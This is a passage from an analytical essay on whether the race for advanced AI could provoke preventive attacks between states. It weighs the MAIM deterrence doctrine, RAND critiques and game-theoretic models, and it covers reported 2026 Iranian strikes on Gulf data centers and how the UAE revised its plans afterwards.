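Three researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, replied the same month in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They doubt that the threat is credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify a war, partly because no obvious threshold separates acceptable AI from dangerous AI. They add that a state might reach superintelligence before anyone attacked and then use it to block the attack. Mazarr restates these objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

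They worry most that the two sides would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity and eventually misread something, in what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. MAIM requires both sides to stay permanently ready to strike first, whereas MAD kept the peace because neither superpower could destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, so neither gained by launching one.

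Hendrycks and colleagues answer the point about hundreds of targets by arguing that sabotage need not mean bombing. They treat physical attack as a last resort, and a hacker who corrupts one training run has achieved some of the same effect. They also present MAIM as a description of the existing situation, so in their view criticizing the doctrine doesn't remove the temptation to sabotage. They ask what the alternative would be, since a government that raced openly for a monopoly would be assuming that its rivals would let it win. A defender can also point out that deterrence has worked with vague red lines. NATO, for example, never specified exactly which Soviet advance would bring a nuclear response.

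The answer about covert sabotage is the strongest of these, but sabotage may not deter the developer. If the developer can't tell why its training run failed, it learns nothing about the rival's threats. If it knows the cause was sabotage, it may press on, as Iran did after the sabotage at Natanz.

Covert sabotage may also stop working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and other tampering, deterrence would rest solely on the threat of ballistic attack, which would be dangerously unstable. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post that sets out this deterrence strategy, itself urges states to protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft by terrorists. Such security will usually make foreign sabotage harder too.

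*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a game-theoretic study, supports half of the MAIM argument. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. To illustrate with invented payoffs, suppose each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country gets 1 more by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage and end up with 1 instead of 3.

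Root therefore agrees that sabotage is to be expected, but in his model it is the bad outcome and does not keep the peace. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or the option of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues also stress these dangers, so they and Root disagree partly about whether shared fear leads governments to threaten each other or to make a deal.

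### When leaders would be most tempted

Burdette and Demelash's RAND study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (later revised as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*), comes closest to testing these claims against the theory of preventive war. They set out the variables that create pressure for preventive attack, apply them to AGI and work through three scenarios. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

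The AI newsletter Import AI quotes their finding that the odds of a preventive attack are highest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever gets there first. These are much the same conditions that Bas and Coe found for a new weapon: a large, probable and lasting shift in power.

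Fearon doubts that AI would give a country a disarming advantage, which weakens the case for a large shift in power, and economic growth takes time to turn into military power. Speed matters because a slow change gives a worried government time to catch up, form alliances or bargain. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with slow progress in fields like biology because discoveries need testing and products need factories. A lead may also be hard to keep, since Chinese firms have so far followed American ones fairly closely and anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy it. But if AI systems came to do most AI research, a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking, and the judgements about the shift's size, speed and duration would all change.

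Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to *preserve* a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This fits the strike condition. A state that already has AGI knows what it is worth, may be stronger because of it, and would be attacking a rival that doesn't have it yet. A state that is behind would have to attack a stronger opponent while guessing at AGI's value. If Burdette and Demelash are right, MAIM focuses on the wrong party, because the leader may be more dangerous than the government trying to catch up. The nuclear precedent suggests that even this danger is modest, since Truman did not attack the Soviet Union to keep the American monopoly on the bomb.

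Import AI points out that people who advise governments face a dilemma, because explaining how powerful AI could become may help officials prepare but may also create the belief that makes an attack tempting. Mazarr thinks neither the American nor the Chinese government sees the race this way so far. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports on Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

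### Copied models and nuclear arsenals

Every term in the strike condition, q × s × Δ > c, is different for an AI buildout than for most of the nuclear programs that states attacked. Governments knew roughly what a bomb could do to them, but with AI, both q and Δ are guesses about something nobody has seen. Two advisers reading the same intelligence reports could reach opposite conclusions because only one of them believes in superintelligence.

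The chance that a strike would stop the program, s, depends on timing. If a firm keeps copies of a finished model in ten places and an attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. The attacker might still wreck the chips needed to run the model for millions of users. But it would do better to strike during training, when the work depends on a particular cluster of machines, just as Israel wanted to bomb Osiraq before the reactor started up. Israel knew roughly when that would be, but a rival can't see from outside when a training run is about to produce something dangerous. Engineers also save copies of a model as it trains, so a strike might not destroy the progress already made.

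The largest difference is in c, because the most likely targets have nuclear weapons. Few of the nuclear programs that states have attacked belonged to countries that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. In one case, though, a state appears to have considered attacking a nuclear-armed rival. In 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear plants, but the Soviet Union never carried one out.

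An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose China thinks it would lose 0.4 of everything at stake if America dominated AI. Suppose also that missile strikes on data centers have a 30 percent chance of stopping the program and a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war in which China loses everything, so c is at least 0.1. Striking becomes tempting only when q exceeds 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.4), or 83 percent. If secret sabotage has only a 10 percent chance of working but its c is 0.01, it becomes tempting when q exceeds 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.4), or 25 percent.

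On these numbers, the critics are right to doubt the threat of bombing, and Hendrycks and colleagues are right to expect sabotage. The danger is that sabotage could escalate to bombing, because a government that caught a saboteur inside its power grid might not know whether the attack was meant to slow an AI model or to prepare for war.

### Making an attack less worthwhile

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, aims to reduce the temptation to attack instead of threatening an attack. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and might cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would improve its intelligence on AI programs in China and elsewhere, and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. The plan centers on resilience, so the United States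 would also hide, disperse, defend and duplicate parts of its AI infrastructure, and prepare the wider society for cyberattacks and disasters.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, call for a more resilient AI ecosystem and for defences against the new military capabilities that AI may give an adversary. The term "rideout" recalls the Cold War idea of riding out an attack, or absorbing it and still being able to respond. The strategy is meant to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes and keep its choices open afterwards, rather than to win the AI race or slow it.

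Unlike a promise, resilience works even if the rival doesn't trust anyone. The pledge not to attack faces Fearon's commitment problem, as Mazarr partly concedes when he says that promises alone would not be enough. His measures can also conflict with each other. If the United States hides data centers from Chinese missiles, it also hides them from Chinese analysts, who may assume the worst about them. Hardening also takes years, and a rival that already feared the program could be tempted to attack before the work was finished, as Netanyahu said Israel had been when Iran was digging deeper. This is less of a worry when the target has nuclear weapons, but it is a reason to build the protection early, before rivals come to fear the program.

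### Data centers in the war over Iran

States have now attacked data centers, though not for the reasons in these theories. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began the war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which tracks data center failures, called it the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Banks and a ride-hailing service in the Gulf reported disruptions.

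The damage to Amazon's data centers lent some support to the claim that these buildings are easy targets. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) points out that their guards, fences and cameras protect against intruders but not missiles. Fire suppression systems added water damage to the structural damage. The sites were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), and Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that customers permanently lost some data. But the outages stayed local. Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions, which is how Mazarr hopes dispersal would work.

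Iran was retaliating in a war already under way, and AI capability does not seem to have been its aim. Its Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because Amazon hosts American military work there. Amazon declined to comment on the claim. The sites Iran hit were ordinary cloud facilities, smaller than the centers firms build for AI. Later that month, the Guards declared that the regional offices and facilities of 18 American technology and AI companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, were legitimate targets (财联社's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026)). In July they claimed to have hit Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

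Iran's later threats did single out AI. In October, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's national security council, warned that data centers and AI sites across the region would be targets if the United States attacked again (Press TV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026)). He repeated the threat to CNN at the end of November, saying that "the heart of the US economy is now right under our feet" (IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*). He predicted a crash worse than that of 1929. He was talking about investors' money and did not suggest that Iran feared what the models could do.

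Rezaei was trying to raise Washington's c in the strike condition, so that renewed war over Iran's nuclear program would look too expensive. Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, thinks Rezaei was also addressing the Gulf governments, which could urge Washington not to attack. The threat is probably exaggerated, because American AI does not depend on Gulf sites alone, as Stephen N R (2026) notes in *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare*.

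After Iranian attacks, the UAE dropped its plan to put the five-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus on a single site of about 26 square kilometres. It now expects to spread most of the campus over several sites and is considering air defences and underground halls, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) and 财联社. Officials may put the most sensitive facilities, such as military data centers, inside mountains. Fordow's mountain location raised suspicion, but since the attacks of March 2026, a data center in the Gulf has had a commercial reason to be built inside a mountain.
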